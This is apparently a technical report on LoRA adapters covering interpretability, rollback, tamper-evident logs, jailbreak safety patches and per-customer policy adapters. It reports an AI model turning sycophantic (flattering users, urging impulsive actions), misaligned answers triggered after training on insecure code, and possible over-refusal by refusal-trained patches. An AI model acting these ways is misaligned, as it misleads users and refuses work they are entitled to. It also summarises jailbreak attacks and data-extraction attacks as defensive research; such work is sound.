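Adapters are easier to interpret at lower rank. At rank 1, the update to each matrix has only one component, so the adapter's activity on a given word is one number per matrix, and a researcher can look up which words make that number large.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) tried this with step-by-step reasoning in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*. They trained a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The adapter had less than 0.03% as many weights as the base model. They compared it with full fine-tuning on three tests, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers.

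| Test | Base model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73% |
| MATH-500 (harder math problems) | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90% |

The adapter covered seven matrices in each of 64 layers, so its whole activity on a word was 448 numbers. Ward and colleagues had a language model examine the passages where each number was largest and describe what those passages had in common. One number was large on the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write when they reconsider a step, and another was large on single-letter math variables. The language model rated only 22% of the numbers as having one clear meaning, about the same as for ordinary units in the base model. They then trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder,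 to re-express the 448 numbers as combinations of about 2,000 features, of which only a few are active at a time. Of these features, 62% had one clear meaning.

These labels describe when a direction is active, which doesn't establish what it does. The researchers added the directions to the model's activations to test for a causal effect, but the results were inconclusive. They needed more than 50 times the normal strength to see a noticeable change, and at that strength the model tended to backtrack repeatedly. They studied only one model, mostly on mathematical reasoning.

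Switching off parts of the adapter gave clearer results. The feed-forward parts mattered more than the attention parts, as in the ALFWorld adapter. With the feed-forward parts off, the model did worse than the base model on one of the three tests, so the attention updates were harmful there without the rest of the adapter.

Very few weights recovered most of the gain, which suggests that the base model could already do much of the reasoning. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) similarly finds that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning mechanisms it already has. But it also finds that training on another model's solutions, which is how Ward and colleagues trained their adapter, changes the mechanisms themselves, so even a tiny adapter may contain something the base model lacks.

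### The same test on a fully retrained model

The on-off test does not require an adapter. A company that has fully retrained a model can send the same request to the old and new versions if it kept the old one and can run both. Keeping the old version means storing a second full-size model instead of a small adapter file. A company that merges an adapter and discards the base model can no longer run the test.

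With both versions, researchers can trace fine-tuning in finer detail too. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, feed the same internal state to the old and new versions of each layer and treat the difference in output as the contribution of fine-tuning. They add up these contributions over all layers and compare their size with that of the old layers' contributions:

TuCo = ‖fine-tuning‖ / (‖pre-training‖ + ‖fine-tuning‖)

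The result is a number between 0 and 1 for a single request. Nuti and colleagues tested three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts built to get around a model's refusals, on seven open models. All three lowered the number, and it was lower still when the attack succeeded. On a 13-billion-weight Llama model, the number separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUC of 0.87. But it only measures how much fine-tuning contributed to the model's internal state, so finding out whether the answer would have been different without fine-tuning still requires running both versions.

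Adapters also make the comparison more specific. If a company retrains one model on twenty tasks and compares the result with the old version, it learns that the training made a difference, but not which task's data was responsible. If each task has its own adapter, the comparison covers only one task's training, though it still can't identify which training examples caused the problem.

The advantage of adapters here is practical, because LoRA and full fine-tuning seem to change a model in similar ways. Gröger and colleagues measured how closely the changes in a model's internal state pointed in a common direction across inputs, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.91 for LoRA and 0.90 for full fine-tuning. Training with an adapter doesn't by itself make a behavior easier to trace to one source.

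### What to change and who is responsible

An engineer who finds an unwanted behavior needs to know what to change to stop it. Adapters help a lot here because the on-off test directly measures the effect of one possible fix. In the invented example, detaching the adapter lowers the rate from 20% to 3%, and removing the system prompt lowers it to 2%. Either change fixes most of the problem, so the engineer can choose the one that harms the product less and then test the result.

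If the engineer relied on the Shapley figures, they would subtract the adapter's 9 points from 20% and expect 11% of answers to still be bad after detaching it, but the true figure is 3%. Even the sign of a Shapley value can mislead. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a formula that scores people as x₁ − x₂². For a person whose x₂ is 4, the Shapley value of x₂ is −3 if x₂ is spread evenly from 2 to 5 across the population, and +12 if it is spread evenly from 2 to 8. Raising x₂ lowers the person's score in both cases, so they can't tell from the sign whether to raise or lower it.

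Adapters help much less with assigning responsibility. Suppose one company supplies the base model, another sells the adapter, and a third writes the system prompt and deploys the product. The base model's maker can point to a bad-answer rate of 1% for the model alone, the adapter's seller to 2% with only the adapter added, and the prompt's author to 3% with only the prompt added. All three figures are accurate, but the deployed product's 20% rate required all three parts together.

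Something can cause a behavior without being to blame for it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that described the model as malicious. Harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" then led the trained model to give misaligned answers. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Testing the trained model with and without the harmless prompt would show that the prompt made a difference, but few people would blame whoever wrote it.

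Deciding who is responsible requires knowing what each company promised, which uses it could foresee, and what it tested before release, none of which can be learned by testing the weights. The law also has its own rules about who is responsible for a modified model. In the invented example, there is a good case for holding the deploying company responsible for not testing the combination. The adapter's seller may never have seen the prompt, but the deployer had all the parts and could have measured the 20% before any customer encountered it.

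## Updating an adapter, rolling it back, and replacing the base model

An operator who updates an adapter has to deploy the new version and be able to roll it back. Keeping the adapter in a separate file makes both easier, because the server can swap adapters while the base model stays in memory. How much easier depends on what the operator kept from earlier versions and on whether the base model stays the same.

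### From a training run to live traffic

Suppose a company's customer-service assistant runs on an adapter called "support", and revision 7 is live. A careful move to revision 8 goes like this:

1. Engineers train the adapter on new examples.
2. They save the result as revision 8, and nobody writes to that file again.
3. They run the full set of tests on revision 8, attached to the exact base model in service, and compare the results with those for revision 7.
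4. The router sends revision 8 a small random share of live conversations.
5. If the answers hold up, the operator switches the pointer, the entry that tells the router which revision "support" currently means.
6. The operator keeps revision 7 where the server can load it.

A rollback then takes one edit, which sets the pointer back to 7.

Saving a revision takes care because training software repeatedly changes the same weights, and an adapter name such as "support" can refer to a different version every few minutes. *OpenTinker* (Zhu and You, 2026), a system for training many adapters on one shared base model, keeps an adapter's name fixed while its weights change. The trainer periodically publishes a snapshot that nobody can alter. Servers generate text only from these snapshots, and the system can trace the text back to the version that produced it. Zhu and You also sketch an update method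 in which the server adds the new version to its table of adapters and leaves the old entry alone, so an answer that starts under revision 7 also finishes under revision 7.

The service in Mind Lab's *MinT* (2026) stores adapter weights separately from the information about them. Each revision holds the adapter's weights from one training step. A separate record for each trained behavior lists the base version it needs, its rank, the matrices it changes and every revision exported. Requests can select a new revision only after the service has written its entry, so a crash during saving can't cause a request to load a half-written file.

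The server also refuses a revision if its base family, rank, target matrices or file layout don't match the base model in memory. Those checks aren't enough, because Chen and colleagues found that old adapters gave many wrong answers on a refreshed model with the same family and shapes as its predecessor. The operator also has to compare exact base versions, which the records in *MinT* include.

Running only a subset of the tests in step 3 saves time but can give a misleading result. Mind Lab's engineers used a quick subset to screen candidate adapters for legal reasoning, and one candidate set a new record on it. On the full benchmark, that candidate scored 0.4858, slightly below the 0.4889 of an earlier version, and they dropped it.

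Sending the new revision only a share of live traffic in step 4 limits the damage from faults that the tests missed, but rare faults take longer to appear when the share is small. Suppose revision 8 gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests and the company gets 100,000 requests a day. With a 1% share, the revision gets 1,000 requests on the first day, and there is a 37% chance that none of them triggers the fault. With a 5% share, that chance is below 1%. If the fault does occur, someone still has to notice the harmful answer.

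The router should split traffic by conversation, not by message. If a server switches revisions mid-conversation, it has to reprocess the text so far. Otherwise, the cache can carry over the old revision's behavior, as in Loos and Eberle's experiments.

Adapters save a lot of time at release. *MinT* compares loading a new adapter with building and loading a merged model. For Qwen3-4B, the adapter took 0.036 seconds and the merged model took 71.8 seconds. For a 30-billion-weight model, the times were 46 and 402 seconds.

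Loading new adapters can slow down requests to those already in use, though. When Mind Lab's engineers made 32 new adapters available to users immediately, 5% of requests to the existing adapters waited more than 24 seconds for the first word. The engineers then had the server load each new adapter in the background and accept requests for it only when it was ready. That cut the 24-second figure to under 10 seconds, and preparing the 32 adapters took almost seven minutes.

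Old adapter revisions take little storage. The same engineers built a catalog of a million rank-1 adapters for a 30-billion-weight model, and a check of 256 found no errors. In another test, adapters that were no longer in memory took about 1.4 seconds each to load. An operator who can't roll back an adapter has probably deleted the old revision or lost track of which base model it belonged to.

### A record that shows tampering

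Stored revisions don't prove that the history is complete. An operator could replace an old file, or leave out an update that went badly. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditableLLM*, make such changes detectable with a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. The fingerprint after update t is

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ‖ H(μₜ ‖ H(Δθₜ) ‖ timeₜ))

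Here H is the hash function, Δθₜ is the change to the adapter's weights, μₜ describes the update (for example, its type and reason), and ‖ joins data end to end. Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so if someone edits the record of update 3, the fingerprints of update 4 and everything after it no longer match. An auditor who holds the latest fingerprint can recompute the chain without seeing the training data.

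The test used Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA adapters that predict film ratings. Logging slowed each training step by 3.4 milliseconds, or 5.7%, and changed accuracy by less than 0.2%.

The auditor has to get the latest fingerprint from somewhere the provider can't change it, because otherwise the provider can recompute the whole chain after an edit. Li and colleagues also assume that the provider runs the logging software honestly during training. They suggest outside time-stamping services or secured hardware as a defense against a provider that trains a model in private and then writes a complete false history to match it. Even an accurate chain doesn't show whether an update was any good. The method also works for full fine-tuning, so it isn't an argument for adapters in particular.

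### What a rollback leaves in place

Setting the pointer back to revision 7 changes which adapter answers the next request. Several things stay as revision 8 left them, or as other people have changed them since:

- If the operator merged revision 8 into the base weights, moving the pointer does nothing.
- If the base model has changed since revision 7 was live, revision 7 on the new base is a combination that nobody has tested.
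- Stored conversations still contain revision 8's answers. When a customer returns, the model reads those answers as part of its input and may carry on in the same way. Summaries and training examples made from the answers have the same problem.
- Actions stay done. If revision 8 approved refunds or deleted files, detaching it reverses none of them.

Good labels help with the last two. If every stored answer and action carries the number of the revision that produced it, as the text in Zhu and You's system does, the operator can find what revision 8 produced. Somebody still has to clean it up, and for an agent that sends emails or moves money, the cleanup can be most of the work.

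### OpenAI's rollback of a whole model

A company can also roll back quickly without adapters. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. The next day, chief executive Sam Altman said the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped to finish it for paid users later that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

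Having the old version still available mattered more than the size of the file. An adapter would have been faster to swap, but most of the harm came in the three days before the company decided to act, which a smaller file wouldn't have shortened.

Adapters might have allowed a more selective rollback. By OpenAI's account, the update combined several changes that had each looked good separately. Withdrawing the model removed all of them, including any that were useful. If each change had been in its own adapter, engineers could have switched them off one at a time to find the cause. But adapters would have helped much less with predicting the fault, because they would have had to run together in the live product, and separate tests would have missed a fault that came from the combination, as they did here.

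The withdrawal also didn't fix the cause. OpenAI planned further changes to its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

### Fixing forward with a safety patch

When someone publishes a new jailbreak, every earlier version is probably vulnerable too, so the operator needs a new fix quickly rather than a rollback. The best evidence that adapters are good for such fixes comes from *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). They trained LoRA adapters on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts, each paired with a safe response, and used no general training data. For comparison, they also trained the full models on the same examples.

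The table gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a benchmark of jailbreak prompts, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. All figures are percentages.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, original model | 40.05 | 18.30 | 56.70 |
| Attack success, LoRA patch | 7.80 | 0.45 | 7.15 |
| Attack success, full fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
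| General knowledge, original model | 70.43 | 54.48 | 56.81 |
| General knowledge, LoRA patch | 69.47 | 53.49 | 53.36 |
| General knowledge, full fine-tuning | 67.22 | 9.34 | 6.25 |

Full fine-tuning on refusals alone made the models almost impossible to jailbreak but left two of them nearly useless. The patched Qwen model lost less than 2% of its original score on each of four capability tests: open-ended conversation, general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The patched Llama model did about as well. The patched Mistral model lost 5% on conversation and 6% on general knowledge.

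Mou and colleagues also tried patching in rounds, which is closer to what a company would do as new attacks come in. They split the 15 types of jailbreak in their training data into three groups and added one group per round. For comparison, they updated the full model in the same rounds with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the attack success rate on WildJailbreak after each round.

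| | Qwen, LoRA patches | Qwen, full model with DPO | Llama, LoRA patches | Llama, full model with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40.05 | 40.05 | 18.30 | 18.30 |
| Round 1 | 32.55 | 33.45 | 10.80 | 12.30 |
| Round 2 | 21.70 | 22.90 | 5.75 | 10.70 |
| Round 3 | 14.55 | 21.35 | 1.50 | 8.65 |

The patches had little effect on capability. After three rounds, Qwen was within 2% of its original score on all four tests, and the largest loss for Llama was 3.6%, on conversation. The full-model updates cut Llama's general-knowledge score by 18%. They also used a different training method, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to LoRA.

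Patching in rounds also worked less well than training once on the whole range of attacks. Qwen ended at 14.55% after three rounds, compared with 7.80% after the single run, and Llama at 1.50% compared with 0.45%. A company that patches in rounds should probably retrain one patch on all its examples periodically.

Mou and colleagues attribute the small capability losses to geometry. They ran an SVD on each update and on the original weights, then compared the input patterns that the strongest components respond to. The LoRA patches overlapped very little with the original weights (similarity typically below 0.1), while full fine-tuning overlapped much more (generally above 0.4). The capability scores are better evidence than this explanation, which I wouldn't rely on much because the comparison mostly covers the eight strongest components out of thousands, and random directions in a space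 that large barely overlap anyway.

The experiments used a fixed set of attacks. Real attackers would look for prompts that get past the new patch, a problem Mou and colleagues leave open. They also did not study models that reason at length before answering. None of their four capability tests measures whether a patched model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, a failure one would expect when all the training examples are refusals. A patch in a separate file also protects only systems whose operators keep it attached.

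### When the base model changes

Replacing the base model removes much of this convenience. The adapter's term is γBAx, where x comes from the base model's earlier layers. Training fitted A to the values of x that the old base produced. A new base produces different values, so the same A and B give a different output.

In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B and trained the base model further on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news articles, one after another, testing the old adapter after each stage. The adapter always did worse than it had on its original base, though still better than no adapter. Its performance dropped least after the last stage, when the base had received the most extra training, so an operator can't predict the drop from the amount of extra training.

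The obvious fix is to retrain every adapter. Xu and colleagues give the example of a provider with 2,000 adapters, each needing about 4 hours on one NVIDIA A100 GPU. Retraining them all would take about 8,000 GPU-hours for every new base model.

Their method reuses what the provider already has. It builds a starting point for the new adapter from two parts:

new adapter = α · (change in the base model) + β · (old adapter)

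The software first compresses the change in the base model to the size of an adapter. It then tries 20 pairs of values for α and β on 512 examples and keeps the best pair. In tests, the best value of β, which scales the old adapter, was between 1.4 and 1.9, so the old adapter usually had to be strengthened. Training continues from that point with a penalty for moving away from it, and the penalty shrinks once the adapter is nearly good enough.

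Xu and colleagues report that this reached the required accuracy up to 8.9 times as fast as training from scratch. That figure is for one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the time fell from 255,328 seconds to 28,802. The first of these times is hard to reconcile with their own totals, which put the entire training run from scratch for that task at 2,791 minutes, or about 167,000 seconds. The total over all six tasks is a safer guide. It fell from 12,628 minutes to 5,437, making training 2.32 times as fast, and average accuracy rose slightly, from 88.8% to 89.9%.

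Most of that saving is possible without the new method. An old adapter is a poor replacement for a new one, but it is a good starting point for training. Loading the old adapter on the new base and training it further took 6,671 minutes and reached 89.2%.

If the 2.32-fold speed-up carried over to the provider with 2,000 adapters, its compute use would fall from 8,000 GPU-hours to about 3,450. The provider would still have to retest every adapter, which would mean about 3.7 million answers with the 1,840-prompt set. Xu and colleagues measured only accuracy on each task, so their results don't show whether the updated adapters refuse harmful requests as reliably as the old ones did. They also simulated the new base model by training the old one a little further, but a real new generation can differ much more.

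### When the old adapter no longer fits

Qwen3.5-2B, for instance, has 24 layers, down from 28 in its predecessor, Qwen3-1.7B. Three quarters of its attention layers are of a new type, and its vocabulary is over 60% larger, so an adapter trained for the old model has nothing to attach to in much of the new one.

Chen and colleagues get around this by transferring the behavior instead of the weights. Their system, Heirloom, moves a phone user's personal adapter to a new base in two phases. First, the old model with its old adapter answers a set of prompts, and the phone saves the answers. For movie tagging these are the probabilities it gives to each of 15 possible tags. The phone then unloads the old model, loads the new one, and trains a new adapter to give the same probabilities. The training minimizes

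KL(p_old ‖ p_new)

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. The comparison is between tags, so it doesn't matter that the two models split text into different pieces.

The phone uses film descriptions left over from earlier use, or general prompts if it has kept none, and needs no record of the tags the user chose. The table gives the average percentage of correct tags for 19 users. The "general adapter" was trained on other people's data, like one a phone vendor might supply. The last row shows how many of the old model's correct answers Heirloom's version got wrong.

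| | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old base, personal adapter | 54.3 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
| New base, general adapter | 38.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| New base, Heirloom | 56.2 | 59.5 | 56.7 |
| New base, retrained on the user's own tags | 56.7 | 61.2 | 57.2 |
| Correct answers lost with Heirloom | 14 | 15 | 13 |

Heirloom kept the old accuracy on all three upgrades. A control experiment confirmed that the knowledge came from the user's old adapter. When the old base answered the prompts with only the general adapter attached, the new model scored 11 to 15 points lower than the old personal model.

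For an auditor, the last row matters more than the averages. About one in seven previously correct answers became wrong, while some previously wrong answers became right. Retraining on the user's own tags was no steadier and lost 15% to 21% of correct answers. Some of this is training noise, since two runs of the same retraining recipe differed by 2 to 3 points in accuracy. Whatever the cause, the new adapter behaves differently despite its similar score, so the old audit doesn't cover it.

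On a OnePlus 15 phone, moving to the 4-billion-weight Qwen model took 38 minutes and 20% of the battery. Heirloom did less well at writing headlines, where retraining on the user's own examples beat it for nine of the ten users.

The method requires the old base model to be available when the new one arrives. On a phone, the two need to overlap for a few minutes. If another firm hosts the base model, the company using the adapters has to collect the old model's answers before the host retires it, and the host sets that date.

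### A base model that someone else controls

Developers who built on Apple's on-device model had very little say over any of this. Apple required a separate adapter for each version of the system model. Its training toolkit went through two beta versions and a full release within one generation of operating systems, and Apple later withdrew both betas. Chen and colleagues counted at least three changes to the on-device model between mid-2025 and June 2026. An app with users on several system versions needed several adapters on a server so that each phone could download the matching one. Apple also told developers to test each adapter, including for safety, on each model version.

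When Apple dropped adapters with version 27, retraining couldn't help because adapters no longer had anything to attach to. *Adapter Training Toolkit* includes a reply to a developer whose apps relied on custom adapters and who wanted to plan for the next toolkit.

Changing models is expensive even for companies that choose the moment themselves. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports an October 2026 survey by the technology news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said that their company had replaced the model in a live AI system in the past year while keeping the application around it. Among those:

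- 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering work, and 36% said it took more than a month.
- 13% said it took almost no effort.
- 45% said that performance dropped and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the old model.

These figures cover model swaps of every kind, and the survey had no question about which parts needed the work. Engineers also fit prompts, tools and tests to a particular model, so a company without adapters would have to do some of the same work. Fine-tuning adds to that work. PayPal's head of AI product, Ren Zhang, told VentureBeat that the company had decided to fine-tune less, partly because "when there's a new model, you have to now fine-tune again".

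### Updates that a regulator reviews in advance

In medicine, a significant change to a model can also require a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many medical devices, including software that uses AI, before they go on sale. A manufacturer that improves its model several times a year would spend much of its time waiting for reviews.

The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with a device. Once the FDA has cleared or approved the device, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The plan should describe the intended modifications and the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and include an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change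 control plan*).

The FDA issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, as final guidance in August 2025. It sets out when a modification still needs a new submission. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that FDA guidance describes the agency's thinking and does not create legally enforceable duties.

An adapter seems well suited to such a plan. A manufacturer could commit to retraining one adapter on new scans every quarter while keeping the base model fixed, and specify the tests and minimum scores required before each revision is released. The revision history and a tamper-evident log would show whether the manufacturer had kept to the plan. The manufacturer could follow the same procedure with a full model, but would have more possible side effects to assess.

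Replacing the base model is a harder case because the manufacturer would have to foresee the replacement well enough to describe it and its tests in advance. The results on stale adapters suggest that few could. A manufacturer that hasn't done so would probably have to file a new submission.

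## Giving each customer its own policy

A hosting company can give every customer its own adapter on one shared base model. A bank's adapter might keep its assistant from giving investment advice, while a game studio's might allow violent stories. Other software decides which adapter each request gets, so a customer's policy applies only if that software selects the right one.

### One request through a shared service

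Suppose an employee of the bank asks the assistant which fund to buy. A well-run service handles the request in five steps:

1. The gateway, the software that receives every request, identifies the customer from a credential that outsiders can't forge.
2. A policy engine checks which adapters that customer may use.
3. The router picks one of them and looks up its live revision.
4. The server runs the base model with that revision attached.
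5. The service logs the customer, the adapter revision, the base version and the system prompt alongside the answer.

The first three steps do the enforcing. Without them, the bank's employee could name the game studio's adapter and borrow its policy.

IBM's published design checks permission before a request reaches the model. *Secure LLM inference* (Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues) gives the example of a software engineer who asks for database code for a customer service platform. The gateway reads the engineer's role, department and clearance from a signed token, and the policy engine confirms access to the engineering adapter. Software then compares the question with the permitted adapters, finds a similarity of 0.91 with the engineering one, and sends the request to a server that has that adapter loaded. A contractor with the same question gets general programming advice from the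 base model alone. The article reports no tests, and its claim that unauthorized users can never reach a restricted adapter holds only if the gateway has no faults and nobody can bypass it to reach the server.

IBM's fallback to the base model makes sense when an adapter holds confidential knowledge, because the base model never learned it, but it is wrong when the adapter holds a restriction. If the bank's ban on investment advice is in its adapter, a failed lookup removes the ban. A service that sells restrictions as adapters should reject requests whose lookup fails or answer them with its strictest adapter. It should also keep each customer's KV cache separate, because a cache can carry over an adapter's behavior.

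The log records which revision the router chose, but it doesn't prove which one ran. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) uses a processor feature that isolates a program from the machine's operator and produces signed evidence of which software started. The customer checks this evidence before sending any input, and the adapter's owner checks it before releasing the key that decrypts the adapter. On 400 test conversations, the protected service gave exactly the same output as ordinary software and took about 0.9% longer. Both ran inside the isolated environment, so that figure doesn't include any slowdown from isolation. The system also serves only one fixed adapter, which wouldn't be enough for a service with hundreds of customers.

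### Sorting training data by who may see it

Access rules can cover what a model knows as well as how it behaves. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) sorts a company's training data by who may see it and trains one adapter on each group of data. In its hospital example, a cardiologist and a finance officer both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist's answer can draw on patient records, while the finance officer's draws only on payroll and supply spending.

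When a question arrives, the software ranks the adapters by how closely the question resembles samples of each group's data. It then attaches the highest-ranked adapter that the user has permission to use.

Fleshman and colleagues tested this on four models with about 7 billion weights each, using text from 21 websites as the 21 groups. They gave a model the first half of a document and measured its perplexity on the second half. Low perplexity usually means the model had trained on the text.

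| Model | Correct adapter | Adapter the software picked | Correct adapter off limits | Document deleted, adapter retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 2.9 | 4.2 | 16.1 | 13.4 |
| Gemma | 1.7 | 3.1 | 68.0 | 25.8 |
| Llama-2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 15.2 | 11.9 |
| Mistral | 1.4 | 1.9 | 28.2 | 15.4 |

As intended, users without permission lost the benefit of the restricted text. The software picked the correct adapter only 69% to 81% of the time, but these mistakes reduced quality without exposing restricted text, because it never picks an adapter the user isn't allowed to use. Averaging the top three adapters instead of using the best one raised Gemma's perplexity from 3.1 to 1,456.

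The last column concerns deletion. If a person withdraws consent or a court orders a company to remove a document, the company retrains only the adapter that learned from it. Fleshman and colleagues estimate that this takes up to 80 times less computing than fine-tuning on all the data again. Deletion is guaranteed only if the base model never saw the document and the company destroys the adapter's old revisions, so it can no longer roll back to them. In *Memory Adapters Enable Fast, Flexible Knowledge Unlearning in LLMs*, Grimes, Kuo and colleagues isolate what a model learns from each document in small modules. An operator can then drop any combination of documents without retraining, even for a single request.

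The software that ranks adapters can itself be a leak, because someone has to fit it to samples from every group. Fleshman and Van Durme (2025), in *SEQR*, avoid this by choosing the adapter that reacts most strongly to the input, which requires no router training. Measuring every reaction in full is slow, so all their adapters share one random, frozen A matrix. The software computes z = Ax once and splits each adapter's B matrix in advance into

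Bᵢ = QᵢRᵢ

Multiplying by Qᵢ doesn't change a vector's length, so Rᵢz has the same length as BᵢAx. Because Rᵢ is tiny, choosing among 1,000 adapters of rank 8 takes only about 64,000 operations on a model that uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. The fastest earlier method with the same guarantee took 33 million.

The strengths first had to be put on a common scale, because otherwise one adapter reacted most strongly to every dataset. The method then averaged 93.5% of the correct adapter's score when choosing among ten adapters for different tasks. But it chooses separately for each word, so a single answer can use several adapters, and audits of individual adapters don't cover those combinations.

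The gateway identifies the customer, so the router can look up that customer's adapter in a table without processing the question. Selecting an adapter by the question's content is useful only when one customer has several adapters.

### Selecting an adapter with a secret key

LOCKET, a Washington State University system described in Shaaban and Elmahallawy's *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), puts the permission check inside the model server. It uses two adapters trained on the same private documents, one on the original text and the other on a copy with names and other personal details masked. A request that begins with the right secret key gets the first adapter, and every other request gets the second. LOCKET is unrelated to *Locket* (2025), which uses adapters to lock paid features.

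A small network called the gate chooses the adapter. The base model processes the request, which has the key at the start, and the gate's only input is the model's internal state at the key's position. That state depends only on the key and whatever precedes it, so nothing a user types afterward can affect the choice. The server then removes the key and runs the request again with the chosen adapter.

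In one attack, the researchers gave the attacker a court document with a name hidden and a list of 50 candidate names. The attacker picked the name to which the model assigned the highest probability. Random guessing succeeds 2% of the time. The table gives the attacker's success rate in percent.

| Model | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.4 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.7 | 5.3 |
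| Gemma-2-2B | 65.8 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.0 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.6 | 7.5 |

The second adapter leaks far less, but the attacker still does three to six times as well as chance. Some of that success may come from clues in the surrounding text. In another experiment, the attacker sent up to 15,000 requests. The number of personal details recovered grew from 3 to 46 with the key and never exceeded 3 without it.

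Leakage without the key depends on how the company trained the second adapter. Shaaban and Elmahallawy tested whether an attacker could tell which documents were in the training data. When the second adapter was trained on masked text, the attack's AUC was 0.69 with the key and 0.63 without it. The AUC fell to 0.50, which is chance, when they trained that adapter with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single record.

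The gate chose correctly for all 3,922 test prompts, including jailbreaks and prompts with a genuine key in the wrong place. When the researchers tried all 128,259 entries of a model's vocabulary in the key's position, only the real key worked. An ordinary lookup table in the gateway would have done the same, so the gate is most useful as a second check behind the gateway. The gate adds under 4% to the total response time but accounts for 42% to 50% of the wait for the first word.

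Anyone who steals a key can use the unmasked adapter until the company revokes the key, and the system can't stop an authorized employee from misusing that access. Shaaban and Elmahallawy leave the study of attackers who adapt their method over many attempts to future work. They also assume that attackers can only send requests, because someone who had the adapter files could load the unmasked one directly.

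### Prompts, filters and adapters compared

A company could put the same policy in a system prompt or a separate filter model. In *Compliance2LoRA*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) compared a prompt with two ways of training the policy into two small reasoning models. One was to fine-tune a separate model for each set of policies. The other used a network that reads the written policies and produces an adapter for the ones switched on. The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3 rated safe with all policies on, and the average number of tokens processed per request on the larger model.

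| | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights | Word fragments per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 70.8 | 80.0 | not reported |
| Policies in the prompt | 87.5 | 93.6 | 2,082 |
| Separately fine-tuned model | 84.5 | 97.0 | 633 |
| Generated adapter | 90.1 | 97.6 | 577 |

The generated adapter beat the prompt by a modest 2.6 and 4.0 points, and the separately fine-tuned model did worse than the prompt on the smaller model. These results come from small models and from a judge that rated one-letter replies unsafe in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests, so they're weak evidence about a large current model, which may follow a written policy much better. The difference in length is clearer, though a server that caches the policy text would avoid some of the repeated processing. A long prompt still takes up memory and leaves less room for the conversation.

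Generating the adapter also avoids storing a separate model for every set of policies. If customers can switch each of n policies on or off, there are 2ⁿ possible sets, so eight policies would need 256 separately fine-tuned models. The switches are imprecise, though. When Pathmanathan and Huang turned off the privacy and sexual-content policies on the larger model, the number of answers that reasoned about misinformation also changed by 34%, even though the misinformation policy was still on. Their tests used new combinations of policies that the network had already seen in training, so they don't show that an operator could write a new policy and get a working adapter.

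Filters are harder to place on the same scale. Venkatesh and colleagues say that filters which scan outputs both miss confidential material and block harmless answers, but they give no figures. A filter does have one advantage over both other methods, because it can block an answer after the main model has already broken the policy. The four points of comparison come out roughly like this:

| | System prompt | Filter model | Adapter |
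|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Good in the test above, but it depends on the model | Depends on the filter, and it works even when the main model fails | Slightly better than the prompt in the test above |
| Cost per customer | Extra text on every request | A second model call on every request | Training and testing for each customer, and little extra per request |
| Time to change | Minutes, plus tests | Minutes if the filter accepts written rules | Hours of training, plus a full set of tests |
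| Reading the policy | Anyone can read it | Readable if the rules are written | Nobody can read it directly |

A prompt can be read in full, but the best method that Swadha and colleagues tried recovered less than half of the key instructions behind an adapter, and almost none when the adapter had learned only from example answers. However, a prompt shows only what the company asked for, and the 87.5% in the first table shows that a model doesn't always comply, so both prompts and adapters need testing.

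For most customers, I would start with a prompt and a shared filter, and train an adapter only where tests show the prompt fails or costs too much. The company should keep a written version of the policy with every adapter revision, so an auditor can check the adapter's behavior against it.

### Testing 500 policies

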